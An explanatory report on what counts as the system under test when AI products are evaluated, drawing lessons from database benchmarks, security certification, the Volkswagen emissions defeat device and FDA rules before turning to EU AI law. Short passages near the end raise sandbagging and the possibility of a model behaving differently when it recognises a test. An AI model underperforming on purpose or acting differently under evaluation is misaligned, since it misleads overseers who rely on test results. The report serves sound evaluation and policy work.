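# What Counts as the System Under Test When Software, Tools or Fine-Tuned Versions Are Left Out

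## What the system under test is

The system under test is whatever a test result is about. When a laboratory reports that a network switch forwards a million packets a second, or that a coding program repairs six bugs in ten, the system under test is the switch or the program. The test also uses instruments, test software and test questions, but the result is not about them. The test boundary separates the system under test from everything else used in the test.

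The boundary of the system under test can be drawn in several places for an AI product. A product sold under one name is usually a trained model plus a good deal of software around it, and testers often work with only some of those parts. A score for one combination may not hold for another, so readers need to know which combination produced it.

### The term in electronics and software

Electronics engineers usually speak of a device under test. *Device under test*, a reference page from IEEE, the engineers' professional association, uses the term for whatever the test plan designates as the device, rather than for a particular class of hardware. The same circuit board can be the device in one test and part of the test fixture in another. Engineers need a boundary between the device and the test equipment because probes, cables and control software introduce errors, which they have to separate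 from the properties of the device. In radio-frequency work, they characterise the fixture and then remove its effect from the result, a process called de-embedding.

The system under test can also be several devices. *Benchmarking Terminology for LAN Switching Devices* (Mandeville, 1998) distinguishes the device under test, a single unit that forwards network traffic, from the system under test, a set of devices that the tester treats as one. Some devices in the set may make forwarding decisions while others are passive, but the tester sends traffic into the set as a whole and measures what comes out.

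A piece of software can rarely be tested cleanly on its own. FD.io, an open-source networking project, explains in *Terminology* that a packet-processing program cannot run without an operating system kernel and other components, and that it shares hardware with them. Its testers therefore measure the whole set and call it the system under test. A language model is similar, because its weights are a file of numbers that does nothing until other software loads it and passes in text.

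Meszaros (2007), writing about automated tests in *Test Double Patterns*, separates the system under test from the "depended-on components" that it calls while it runs. Specify's *SUT (System Under Test)* reproduces his definition, under which the system under test varies with the test. It may be one class or method when a programmer checks a small unit, and is probably the entire application when a customer checks the product. A database could therefore be outside the system under test in the programmer's test but part of it in the customer's.

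### Test runner, tasks and environment

An AI test needs tasks, software to administer them and an environment for the system to work in. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude developer Anthropic, defines a task as one problem with defined inputs and success criteria, and a trial as one attempt at a task. It also distinguishes two kinds of harness. The evaluation harness, which is part of the test, presents the tasks, records the steps and grades the results. The agent harness, or scaffold, which is part of the system being tested, lets a model act by handling its inputs and its calls to other programs.

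A bug in the evaluation harness, or test runner, is a measurement error, whereas a bug in the scaffold is part of the product and will affect customers too. The test runner and the scaffold are easy to confuse because a test runner may also supply instructions and tools, which the vendor supplies in the finished product.

The environment is what the system acts on during a test, such as a copy of a code repository or a mailbox. Software testers often use the word more broadly. One definition in *The software testing technical terms*, a glossary from the testing company imbus, includes hardware, simulators, software tools and anything else that supports the test, so it would also cover the test runner. The narrower sense is useful for AI agents (systems that carry out a task over many steps) because what an agent reports can differ from what it actually did. Anthropic gives the example of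 an agent that says it has booked a flight, where the grader should check the database for the reservation.

The term "test item" also has two meanings. In imbus' glossary it is the thing that testers examine, but in AI evaluation it is a single question, as in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

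### The parts of an AI product

*How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute, presents the model as the core engine and the AI system as the complete product around it. Splitting that product into five parts helps with testing.

The weights are the numbers that training produces and that turn an input into an output. In this context, "model" means the weights, although legal definitions differ. Further training changes the weights and produces a fine-tuned variant. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts AI models, explains that a model alone only takes in text, produces text and stops, and keeps no memory between calls. It can produce a request to use a tool, but other software has to carry out the request.

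The scaffold directs the model through a task. Hugging Face's glossary divides it into "scaffolding", the material the model works from (standing instructions, tool descriptions and whatever it retains from earlier steps), and the "harness", the loop that calls the model, runs its tool requests and determines when to stop. But the glossary notes that many people use "harness" for everything except the model. The distinction matters mainly to people who train models, and "scaffold" can refer to both parts.

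Tools are external functions that the model can call, such as a search engine or a code interpreter. Safeguards are measures against harmful output or action. Some, such as a filter that screens answers, run outside the model's weights. Refusal training changes the weights to teach a model to decline certain requests, so the model may still refuse after a tester switches off every filter. Vendor control software consists of the scaffolds and filters that a supplier operates, plus any router that chooses which model receives a request.

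The last part is the computing budget, which sets how much text the system may generate, how much time or money it may spend on a task, and how many attempts it gets. The budget also includes the "reasoning effort" setting found in many models, which controls how much they work through before they answer.

### A notation for configurations

A configuration is one exact combination of these parts:

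c = (w, h, t, g, b)

A configuration c consists of the weights w, the scaffold (or harness) h, the tools t, the safeguards outside the weights (guardrails) g and the computing budget b. A version of the model without refusal training counts as a different w. If T is the set of test tasks, including the rules for scoring them, then S(c, T) is the result of configuration c on those tasks. If a score is published with only the weights named, the other four parts of c are left unspecified.

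Outputs vary from run to run, so testers estimate S from repeated trials, and the result depends on how they combine them. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of trials. If the trials are independent, the chance that it succeeds three times in a row is 0.75³, or about 42%, and the chance that it succeeds at least once in three is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. The three attempts are part of b if a user can run the product three times and keep the answer that works, but they are part of the measurement if the tester repeats the task only to reduce noise.

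A component that is left out may be absent or replaced by a substitute. A tester who gives the model no tools sets t = ∅, where ∅ means "nothing", while one who substitutes other tools changes t to some other t′. Meszaros calls such a substitute a test double. It has to accept the same calls as the original but need not behave exactly like it. For example, an imitation payment service could approve every card. Meszaros warns that a tester who uses a double is examining a different configuration from the one in production, and he recommends at least one test with the real component.

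Finally, the tester may fix a component that users can adjust at one value throughout the test. Suppose a product offers low, medium and high reasoning effort and the tester runs only medium. The result then covers only one of the three values of b, although no component appears to be missing. A budget can be left out only in this way, because a system with a budget of zero produces nothing. In each of these cases the tester obtains S(c′, T) for some c′ other than the product's c. Only measurement can show how closely this result agrees with S(c, T).

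### One coding assistant, four configurations

A tester might ask a commercial coding assistant to repair a login page that lets people in when they leave the password field empty, a task adapted from Anthropic's guide. Two short programs would then check that the repaired page rejects both an empty password and a missing one.

With the bare model, the tester has to find the faulty file and paste it into the prompt. The model returns a corrected version in one reply, and the test runner saves it and runs the checks. With the scaffold, the model can search the repository, edit files, run the checks itself and try again after a failure. The tester runs it on an isolated copy of the repository, with a substitute terminal and without the company's filters.

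The full product has the real tools, the budget that paying customers get, and the filters, one of which blocks requests that look like hacking. That filter might block this repair, because a description of a login flaw can resemble preparation for an attack. Singapore AISI advises evaluators of AI systems to work at this level by accessing the system as its users do and reproducing its tools and filters. In the last configuration, a bank has trained the model further on the bank's own code, which replaces w with w′ and leaves the rest unchanged.

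| Configuration | In symbols | Question that a test would answer |
|---|---|---|
| Bare model | (w, ∅, ∅, ∅, b₁) | Can the model write a correct repair once somebody has found the right file? |
| Model with scaffold | (w, h, t′, ∅, b₂) | Can the model find and repair the flaw by itself when this scaffold directs it? |
| Full product | (w, h, t, g, b) | Will a paying customer get a working repair? |
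| Customer's fine-tuned version | (w′, h, t, g, b) | Will the bank's programmers get one? |

The tasks partly depend on the configuration. Anthropic's version of the login task, built to illustrate many kinds of grader, also checks whether the agent called the tools for reading files, editing them and running tests. A bare model would fail that check however good its repair was, so comparing the first two rows of the table requires grading only the finished code.

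### What people test for

The terms for these activities are still unsettled. NIST, the US agency for measurement standards, proposed definitions in its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline for a future international standard. Evaluation means finding out, by a documented method, whether or how far something meets a set of criteria. Testing is one method of evaluation that follows a strictly specified, repeatable procedure, such as counting how many inputs from a fixed dataset receive the expected response.

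Verification evaluates whether a product matches the specification its builders worked to, and validation evaluates whether it meets the needs of its intended use. If the coding assistant's specification forbids changes outside the project folder, an engineer can verify that the assistant complies without knowing who the customer is. To validate the assistant for the bank, someone has to know what work the bank's programmers do.

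NIST also gives an example of a test whose object does not match its objective. An organisation wants to know whether its AI system is secure but examines only the model, so its findings omit the infrastructure and do not reflect the security of the system. The scheme remains provisional. In August 2026 NIST still listed the document as a draft outline and, with *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), asked the public to comment on the definitions of the same four words.

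Verification and validation both check a product against a requirement. The tester asks whether S(c, T) reaches some threshold r, where c is the product as customers will use it. NIST (2025) tested products of this kind in its ARIA evaluation programme. The ARIA glossary calls the system being tested an "application", meaning a system based on generative AI that NIST reaches through a programming interface. Developers do something similar when they run what Anthropic calls regression evals, which check that an agent still handles the tasks it handled before. The agent should pass these evals nearly every time.

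People who compare models vary w and try to keep everything else equal, so that a difference between S((w₁, h, t, g, b), T) and S((w₂, h, t, g, b), T) comes from the weights. However, equal conditions are not always fair, because a prompt that suits one model can work badly on another. For this reason, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science holds that prompts and settings may have to differ between models, though scoring should always be the same. A tester can therefore give all models the same h and b, or give each model the best h and b available. These two comparisons can produce different rankings.

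The remaining purpose is to find how much a capable user could get from a model. This matters most for misuse, where the user may be skilled and patient and may have found a way round the filters. The tester wants to measure capability, which is the level of performance a model can reach on some kind of task under favourable conditions, whatever it does by default. If R is the set of scaffolds, tools, safeguards and budgets that such a user could put together, the capability of w on the tasks T is the largest value of S((w, h, t, g, b), T) over all the combinations in R. Safeguards are often missing from these tests on purpose. Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that developers frequently give models with reduced or removed safeguards to CAISI, the NIST centre that examines advanced AI for the US government.

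Nobody can try every combination in R, so testers search by rewriting prompts, raising the reasoning effort and adjusting other settings. This is called elicitation. (The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science uses the word more broadly, to mean bringing out whatever level of ability the test is meant to measure, which need not be the maximum.) If the search stops early, the best score is too low, because some untried scaffold would have done better. The score can also be too high if testers tune their prompts on the same questions they later report, because the prompts then fit those particular questions. The network's remedy is to divide the questions before starting: two to five for informal exploration, roughly 70–80% for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% for the final score, which testers do not look at until tuning is over.

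## How compliance tests outside AI draw the boundary

Database vendors, security laboratories, car regulators and medical reviewers had to decide what a test result covers long before anyone sold AI products. Their rules differ considerably, but all of them define the boundary in writing. In two of these fields, a public dispute showed that a written boundary was not enough.

### Computer performance benchmarks

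In the mid-1980s, computer vendors advertised speeds measured with TP1, an IBM benchmark that imitated transactions at cash machines. Shanley (1998) reports in *Origins of the TPC and the first 10 years* that TP1 inflated these speeds by leaving out the network and the people using the machines, and that nobody supervised how vendors ran it. The computer scientist Jim Gray and 24 others published a fuller test, DebitCredit, in 1985, but vendors often dropped requirements that hurt their results. In August 1988, eight companies formed the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC) to address these problems.

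The council's members soon disagreed about the boundary. Their first benchmark, TPC-A, covered the whole path from the user's terminal across the network to the database. TPC-B, published in 1990, kept the same banking transaction but removed the network and the users. Its supporters, who included companies that sold servers and database software, thought it was closer to what their customers bought. Opponents expected it to reduce the load on the system, making speeds too high and prices too low. They also expected confusion, because both benchmarks reported transactions per second. Both sides had a point. A customer who buys only a database server wants a figure for the server, but using the same unit for two different boundaries encourages readers to compare figures that are not comparable.

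TPC-C, a later benchmark that simulates a company processing orders, has much more detailed rules. TPC (2010) defines the system under test as the computers that process the orders, any front-end machines, the database host with its software, the storage, and the network equipment that connects them. The system under test excludes the driver, a separate machine that AI testers would call a test runner. The driver simulates people at terminals, sends their orders and records how long the responses take.

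A vendor could cheat by moving work onto the driver, whose speed and price do not count. TPC therefore treats any software on the driver that does not imitate users or take measurements as part of the system under test, and it forbids keeping copies of any part of the database there. A vendor that cannot afford to run a real component, such as client software on a very large number of workstations, may simulate it on the driver but must show that the simulation does not improve the result. For a terminal concentrator, a device that merges traffic from many terminals, the vendor connects a real one to the fully loaded system and compares its response times with those of the simulated one. The vendor must then adjust the published response times to cover any extra delay from the real device. Meszaros advises running at least one test with the real component for the same purpose, but TPC makes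 this kind of check a condition of publishing.

The price rule requires vendors to publish the cost per unit of throughput. TPC starts from the premise that the priced system and the tested system are the same, with listed exceptions such as the terminals. Extra hardware that raises the speed therefore raises the published cost too. If a disk or a cable goes off the market before publication, the vendor may substitute another, but it may not substitute the server, the operating system or the database software.

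Each TPC Benchmark C result comes with a full disclosure report, which should let a customer reproduce the result. The report includes the application code, diagrams of the measured and priced configurations, an explanation of how the two differ, and every customer-adjustable setting that the vendor changed from its default. Fujitsu's *TPC Benchmark C Full Disclosure Report* (2008) lists "99 Front-Ends" next to the server's name on its title page, so a reader can see that the score covers more than the server. Certified auditors must approve each result before publication. Unisys' *TPC Benchmark C Full Disclosure Report* (2005) names the auditor who verified the configuration, method and pricing.

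Disclosure did not prevent a dispute over Oracle's database in 1993. The Standish Group, a consulting firm, charged that Oracle had added an option called discrete transactions solely to raise its TPC-A scores. Oracle replied that it had followed the letter of the rules, and Shanley concedes that it had some justification. The rules required commercially available software, so an option that no ordinary customer would use could qualify if it was part of a commercial product. The council never ruled on Oracle's option. In September 1993 it banned "benchmark specials", meaning anything that improves benchmark results without improving performance or pricing in real use. Oracle withdrew all its results by October 1994, without testing the option against the new rule.

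TPC decides what counts as a special by weighing the evidence on eight questions, including whether the vendor documents and supports the feature, whether it takes uncommon skill to use, and whether customers in that market use it. No single answer is decisive. TPC applies similar reasoning to a technique that reorganises a database program to suit one workload, which is a little like fine-tuning a model for a test. A vendor may do this if it discloses the procedure, if a customer could reasonably do the same to the shipped program, and if the database supplier supports the result. The vendor must also use the same optimised program in every audited phase of the benchmark.

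### Security certification

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. The vendor writes a document called a security target, which identifies the "target of evaluation". This is the system under test, and it can be only part of the product as sold. The document also lists the threats, the security objectives and the functions meant to meet those objectives. Evaluators check the target of evaluation against these statements.

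The product cannot prevent every threat, so the security target also contains assumptions, which concern only the environment in which the product operates. A vendor that assumes the customer keeps the device in a locked room, for example, must state a matching objective for the environment. A rationale must show that the objectives together address every threat and assumption. If the product does not stop a thief from opening the case, the security target must therefore assign that protection to the environment.

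Suppose, for illustration, that a vendor sells an office router with four functions. It filters traffic, lets administrators log in over an encrypted connection, offers an older unencrypted login, and lets staff connect from home. The vendor's security target could treat them like this:

| Part of the router | Place in the security target | What the customer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic filter, software version 4.2 | Inside the target of evaluation | Install that version |
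| Encrypted login | Inside the target of evaluation | Use it for all administration |
| Physical protection | Assumption about the environment | Keep the router in a locked room |
| Unencrypted login | Excluded function | Leave it switched off |
| Connections from home | Excluded function | Leave them switched off |

If a customer switches on the unencrypted login, the product's model name still appears on a certificate, but the evaluators examined the product with that login off. An intruder who can read the local network might now collect the administrator's password and change the filter rules, so the excluded login can undo the filtering that passed evaluation. The exclusion is honest, and even useful, if customers read it and can follow it, but it is much less useful if most of them need to connect from home.

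The vendor's control over the boundary is an obvious weakness. Common Criteria limits this control with protection profiles, which are generic sets of requirements that a security target has to meet if the vendor claims it conforms to them. Buyers also see an assurance level from 1 to 7, which indicates how deeply and rigorously the evaluators worked. A product can have a high level even if they evaluated only a small part of it.

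### Vehicle emissions

Before a carmaker could sell a new model in the United States, it needed a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). According to the plea agreement between Volkswagen and the Department of Justice, the application had to include results from standard tests for nitrogen oxides (NOx), a group of harmful exhaust gases. In a laboratory, the car ran on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. It followed published drive cycles, which set the speed at each moment. Using the same cycles for every car made results comparable, but it also meant that carmakers knew the test in advance.

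The application also had to describe and justify each "auxiliary emission control device", meaning any design element, including software, that senses conditions such as speed or temperature and changes how the emission controls work in response. Regulators had to decide whether each device weakened the emission controls in normal driving. If it did, they had to decide whether the test substantially covered it or the carmaker had a good enough reason for it, such as protecting the engine from damage. If neither was true, the device was a "defeat device", and EPA would not certify the car.

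Volkswagen's supervisors realised in about 2006 that they could not design a diesel engine that would meet the stricter American NOx limits and also attract enough buyers. Engineers working under them wrote software that compared how the car was running with the standard drive cycles. If the pattern matched, the car ran in a mode that met the limits, and otherwise it ran in one with much weaker emission controls. Volkswagen admitted all this in the agreement, including that NOx on the road was sometimes 35 times the standard.

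Running a car on rollers was probably not enough to trigger the test mode. When car reviewers put a Jetta on a dynamometer in 2015, a technician took the dashboard warning lights as proof that the car had switched modes. *TFLCar's Jetta Dyno Test Doesn't Show Us "Test Mode"* (The Truth About Cars, 2015) called such a switch very unlikely, because it also depended on conditions such as steering angle and barometric pressure.

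The weaker mode had commercial advantages. The Department of Justice's *Second Superseding Indictment*, which charged six Volkswagen managers, alleges that larger 3.0-litre cars injected less AdBlue, a fluid that cleans the exhaust, during ordinary driving. The cars could then have a smaller fluid tank, which left more room in the boot, and go longer between services. The indictment also alleges that when parts began to fail in some 2.0-litre cars in 2012, engineers suspected that those cars had stayed in the compliant test mode on the road, which put more stress on the exhaust system than it was built for.

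The discovery began with a study with a different aim. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, wanted to show European lawmakers that diesel cars could achieve low NOx emissions, and American cars seemed a good example. It asked for proposals in November 2012, according to a timeline from CAFEE (2019), the West Virginia University research centre that did the work. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reported the results.

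West Virginia University researchers tested three diesel cars with a portable instrument that measures exhaust while the car is moving. ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S* describes set routes chosen to represent driving in major Californian population centres, plus a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways, between California and Washington State. Two of the cars were also tested in the California regulator's laboratory, so each car's laboratory and road emissions could be compared. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) reported that on the road one car emitted 15 to 35 times as much NOx as the standard allowed, and another emitted 5 to 20 times as much.

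These figures showed a large discrepancy but not its cause. A faulty part or unusual driving could have contributed, and the question was not settled until more than a year after the final report of May 2014. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that when federal and Californian regulators demanded an explanation, Volkswagen disclosed a second engine calibration, intended to run only during certification tests. CAFEE dates the admission to 3 September 2015. EPA issued a notice of violation fifteen days later. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, about 590,000 cars in the United States from model years 2009 to 2016 had such software. Their NOx emissions were up to 40 times the standard in the 2.0-litre cars and up to nine times in the 3.0-litre ones. In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and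 pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion.

The laboratory tested complete cars with the software running, and its tailpipe readings were correct. In the notation for configurations, it obtained S(c, T) for the real c, but its tasks T never exercised the other mode. When the tasks were road driving, T′, the result S(c, T′) was many times worse. Changing the tasks exposed this difference, whereas adding components to the system under test would not have helped, since it already contained all of them.

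An innocent omission can produce a similar gap. A carmaker might reduce emission control in extreme cold to protect the engine, and the laboratory might never test at that temperature, so its readings would miss a mode that some drivers encounter. Regulators cannot tell an oversight from fraud by the road figures alone, because the difference depends on the purpose of the switch and whether the carmaker discloses it.

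The disclosure rules already covered software like Volkswagen's, and the company broke them by not disclosing it, so requiring more disclosure on paper would not have been enough. On 25 September 2015, a week after the notice of violation, EPA announced that it would screen for defeat devices in its compliance programmes. EPA's *Other Documents and Reports* lists on-road emission reports for Volkswagen from 2017 and 2018.

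In Europe, work on road tests had started before the scandal. ICCT (2014) analysed 97 trips by 15 diesel cars, covering about 6,400 kilometres. Almost all of its European data came from members of a European Commission working group that was already preparing to add real driving to the approval process for new cars. Road tests are harder to repeat exactly because traffic and weather vary, but they are also harder for software to recognise, which is worth some loss of precision.

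### Medical products with several functions

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews some medical products before they go on sale, but a single product can combine functions that need review with others that do not. The FDA's *Multiple Function Device Products* (2020) sets out a policy for these products. The guidance is non-binding, so manufacturers may use another approach that satisfies the law.

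The guidance defines a function as a distinct purpose of the product, so software that stores, transfers and analyses data has three functions. The "device function-under-review" is the one FDA examines before sale. The "other functions" may not count as medical devices, may be exempt from this review, or may belong to a low-risk group for which FDA has chosen not to enforce its requirements.

Reviewers still consider a function that is left outside the review. The manufacturer first has to work out whether that function affects the safety or effectiveness of the function under review and, if so, whether the effect could increase risk or make performance worse. For the first step, the guidance suggests checking whether the other function supplies data for a critical calculation and whether the two share code, memory, a processor or a screen. A shared processor matters because a busy background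 task could slow down a time-critical one.

If another function could harm the function under review, the manufacturer must document the effect in the submission, with the hazard analysis and suitable tests. A beneficial effect, such as a faster calculation, needs the same documentation only if the manufacturer wants to mention it in the product's labelling. The manufacturer also has to confirm that the function under review is not harmed if the helpful function fails. The manufacturer keeps all of these assessments, including any finding of no effect, in its quality records, which inspectors can request.

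One of FDA's hypothetical examples is a phone app that detects skin cancer in photographs. FDA reviews the app but not the phone or its camera, except for their effect on the diagnosis. A poor camera could lead to a wrong diagnosis, so the app's manufacturer has to test that built-in cameras produce adequate images and that phones have enough computing power. The manufacturer does not have to test the phone's electrical safety.

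In another example, a product diagnoses brain injury from electrical signals in the brain and answers to an electronic questionnaire. The questionnaire is outside the review, but its answers affect the diagnosis, so the manufacturer has to limit inaccurate entries and show that the algorithm can detect them. In a further example, a cosmetic device that delivers energy to the body has an optional app for uploading treatment data. The app cannot transmit while the device is delivering energy, so FDA concludes that it does not affect the energy delivery and that the submission needs no documentation of the app.

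The guidance recommends designing products so that functions can be separated in this way, because a well-separated function is easier to review independently. It is stricter on cybersecurity, where manufacturers should assume that someone could use the other function, deliberately or by accident, to harm the one under review. When a manufacturer later changes an excluded function, it has to assess the effect again, and some changes need a new submission. An approved product may contain functions that FDA has not assessed, and FDA intends to make that clear in the public summary. In its model statement, FDA says it looked at such functions only for possible harm to the reviewed ones, or for a benefit claimed in the labelling.

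### Speed tests for language-model services

*Performance Benchmarking Profiles for Large Language Model Serving Systems* (Gaikwad, 2026) applies this kind of boundary-setting to language models. The proposal is an individual researcher's Internet-Draft, a type of working document used by the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. It is mainly about speed and is not a safety standard. The draft expires in February 2027 and may change before then.

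A user's request often passes through several programs before it reaches a model. A gateway checks who the user is and chooses where to send the request, a firewall inspects the text, and an engine runs the model. If one company measures waiting time at the engine and another at the user's computer, their figures cover different systems. The draft therefore defines four boundaries.

| System under test | Inside the boundary | Outside the boundary |
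|---|---|---|
| Model engine | Weights, the software that runs them, scheduling, memory management | User authentication, content inspection, routing between engines |
| AI gateway | Authentication, routing, stored answers, rate limits, retries | Running the model, safety inspection |
| AI firewall | Inspection of prompts and outputs, decisions to block or change them | Running the model, authentication |
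| Compound system | Planning, several model calls, document search, built-in tools, stored conversation | User-supplied plugins, external services |

The compound system comes closest to a complete AI product. Testers measure the delay from an outside service, such as a weather forecast, even though the service itself is outside the boundary. Gaikwad entirely excludes plugins that users upload, because he includes only what the operator deploys and controls. This makes comparisons cleaner, but a customer who depends on plugins may get something rather different from the tested system.

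The draft's method for separating the components is differential measurement. The tester runs the engine by itself, runs the same workload through the gateway to the same engine, and subtracts:

gateway overhead = time with gateway and engine − time with engine alone

"Time" can mean the wait until the first piece of the answer appears. In the draft's example, the engine takes 180 milliseconds by itself, 195 with only the gateway added, and 225 with only the firewall's inspection of incoming text added. The gateway therefore adds 15 milliseconds and the firewall 45, so the three together should take 240. The full system takes 252 because the firewall also inspects outgoing text, which adds 12.

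The prediction can also fail. If the parts do not add up to the measured whole, they are interacting, and the draft calls for testers to document how. Suppose the gateway stores answers to common questions and returns them without calling the model. The engine then receives mostly unusual questions, so a test of the engine on ordinary traffic no longer represents its work in the product. Time limits can also be mismatched. If the gateway times out after 10 seconds and the engine finishes at 12, the gateway returns an error, but a test of the engine alone would count the request as a success.

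Gaikwad's draft also covers some measures of accuracy, where what counts as an error depends on the boundary. A firewall's false positives are the harmless requests it blocks. A user may also meet refusals from the model, business rules or a rate limit, so the whole system's rate of wrongful refusals can be higher than the firewall's. Gaikwad tells testers to attribute refusals to their source where they can. Testers who cover only incoming prompts may not claim that the firewall protects against harmful output.

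### What carries over to AI

These practices vary more in where they draw the boundary than in who has to defend it. The party that wants the favourable result has to justify the omission, so readers need not assume that it was harmless. A benchmark vendor has to show that a simulated component does not inflate the result, a device manufacturer has to show that an unreviewed function does no harm, and a carmaker has to justify software that changes the emission controls. The Volkswagen case shows the risk of relying on those explanations alone, so somebody independent also has to test the product under conditions that its maker did not choose.

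AI testers can adopt all of this, but several of the older methods depend on properties that AI products lack. FDA's approach works best when engineers can separate one function from another. A coding assistant's file reader supplies the text that the model uses to write its repair, so the answer to the guidance's question about critical data is yes almost by definition. An output filter may be a separate program, but no partition separates a model's trained refusals from its skills.

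Differential measurement has a related problem with task success, which often doesn't add up across components the way delays in a chain of programs do, at least roughly. A model that can repair a file but has no way to find it may fail every task without a search tool and pass most of them with one, while a weaker model may gain nothing from the same tool. In such cases, a tester can't measure a fixed "tool effect" once and add it to other models' scores.

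The ban on benchmark specials can be the wrong rule for an AI test. TPC is suspicious of a configuration that takes uncommon skill, since ordinary customers will never get that performance. That suspicion is right for a coding assistant's advertised score. But in a test for dangerous capabilities, an elaborate scaffold that only an expert would build is a legitimate part of elicitation.

Volkswagen's engineers had to write the switch that changed how the cars ran during emissions tests, and it left traces in software and emails that investigators could read. A language model receives its test tasks as text, and training could in principle lead it to respond differently to text that looks like a test, even if no engineer intended it. A duty to disclose would not catch such a switch if the developer didn't know it existed.

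## What AI rules name as the thing to be assessed

Lawmakers who regulate AI also have to define what an assessment covers, which is hard because AI products keep changing. A developer may retrain a model, a customer may fine-tune it, and another company may connect it to new tools, all under one product name. Some of the main rules in Europe and the United States apply to the model and others to the finished product, while the audits in a recent White House accord cover a company's own controls.

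### Models and systems in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, distinguishes models from systems. A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and companies can build it into many products. An AI system is the working product that turns inputs into predictions, text or decisions. Under the Act's recitals, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. In the notation for configurations, the model is roughly w and the system is the whole of c.

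Under the EU AI Act, every developer of a general-purpose model has documentation and copyright duties, with some exemptions for open-source releases. Only developers of models "with systemic risk", meaning large-scale risks specific to the most capable models, must also evaluate the model and reduce its risks. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps.

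The Act reserves its fullest assessment of systems for "high-risk" uses, such as deciding who gets a loan or a job. The provider, usually the company that sells the system under its own name, must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets requirements such as accuracy and human oversight.

One product can fall under both sets of rules. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that a company that puts its own model into its own chatbot has duties for both the model and the system. If different companies make the model and the chatbot, each has the duties for its own part.

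This division can leave the effects of a scaffold untested. A coding assistant that a start-up builds on another company's model is usually not high-risk, so the start-up doesn't need a conformity assessment. It doesn't have a model developer's duties either, because it did not train the model. If its scaffold makes the model much better at breaking into computers, only the model's developer has a legal duty to test for that ability, and the developer may never have seen the scaffold.

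Whether safeguards count also depends on what is being assessed. A developer whose model passes the compute threshold can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, but the European Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason, because the classification depends on what the model could do without them.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, bans AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. Its recitals say that developers may build the technical capability but may not sell a system intended to make such images. They also may not sell one that foreseeably and reproducibly makes them, unless it has reasonable and adequate safeguards, such as refusal training or output filters. An assessor therefore has to test the system with its safeguards on, because the safeguards can determine whether it is legal.

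Under the Act, a change made after a system goes on sale is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not plan for it in the original conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. A high-risk system that is substantially modified needs a new conformity assessment. For a system that keeps learning, changes that the provider described in advance do not count as substantial.

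Anyone who substantially modifies another company's high-risk system, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose, becomes the system's provider. A bank that buys a general chatbot and uses it to score loan applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even though it hasn't changed the weights. If instead the supplier doubles the chatbot's computing budget and gives it a tool for scanning networks, the chatbot may become more dangerous, but the change does not require a conformity assessment because the chatbot was never high-risk in the legal sense.

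### What "model" means in the Code of Practice

The Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, but gives little detail on which version to evaluate. A voluntary code, written by independent experts, is more detailed. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the code was published on 10 July 2025, and the Commission and the AI Board, which represents member states, have confirmed that it is an adequate way to show compliance. Twenty-one companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have signed all of it, while xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show their compliance in some other way.

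The Safety and Security chapter covers only models with systemic risk. According to its glossary, one model can have many versions that differ in fine-tuning, tools or safeguards. "Model" therefore refers to a set of versions, and which ones are relevant depends on what the developer is doing.

In risk assessment, "model" generally means all the versions that together create the systemic risk. These include the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and versions in wide use. Suppose a company has a flagship model, a copy without refusal training that only its researchers use, and a cheaper version that serves most customers. The assessment has to cover the research copy, even though it is not for sale, because it shows what someone could obtain by theft or jailbreaking. It also has to cover the cheaper version, because even a rare fault can do a lot of harm over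 millions of conversations.

In comparisons between models, the same word means a single version. This narrower meaning matters when a developer wants an exemption from some of the chapter's requirements.

The glossary doesn't list scaffolds or computing budgets among the differences between versions, but one of the chapter's recitals covers them. Under that recital, the chapter applies to models and not systems, but the assessment should still include the system architecture, the surrounding software and the computing power available when the model runs, as far as the developer can reasonably foresee them. The developer therefore has to predict what other companies will build, and all five parts of a configuration are relevant to the assessment of a "model".

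A signatory must also update its report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, if further training, new tools or a larger computing budget materially changes what the model can do. If the signatory makes such a change deliberately, it must complete a full risk assessment before customers receive the changed model, but it can reuse any parts of the old assessment that still apply.

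### How hard evaluators have to try

Appendix 3.2 of the chapter sets the standard for elicitation. Developers agree to use state-of-the-art methods to avoid underestimating the model and to reduce the chance of sandbagging, where the model deliberately performs badly in the test. They can adapt the computing budget, scaffold and tools, rewrite prompts, and fine-tune the model.

Testers have to at least match the elicitation ability of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario under study. If the scenario is a criminal group attacking a hospital's network, a few prompts in a chat window are not enough, because such a group could write its own scaffold and look for ways around refusals. The Code doesn't say how much skill or money to assume, but for theft of the weights it describes outside attackers as comparable to about ten experienced professionals with several months and up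 to €1 million. A similar description for elicitation would make it easier to judge whether a test was thorough enough.

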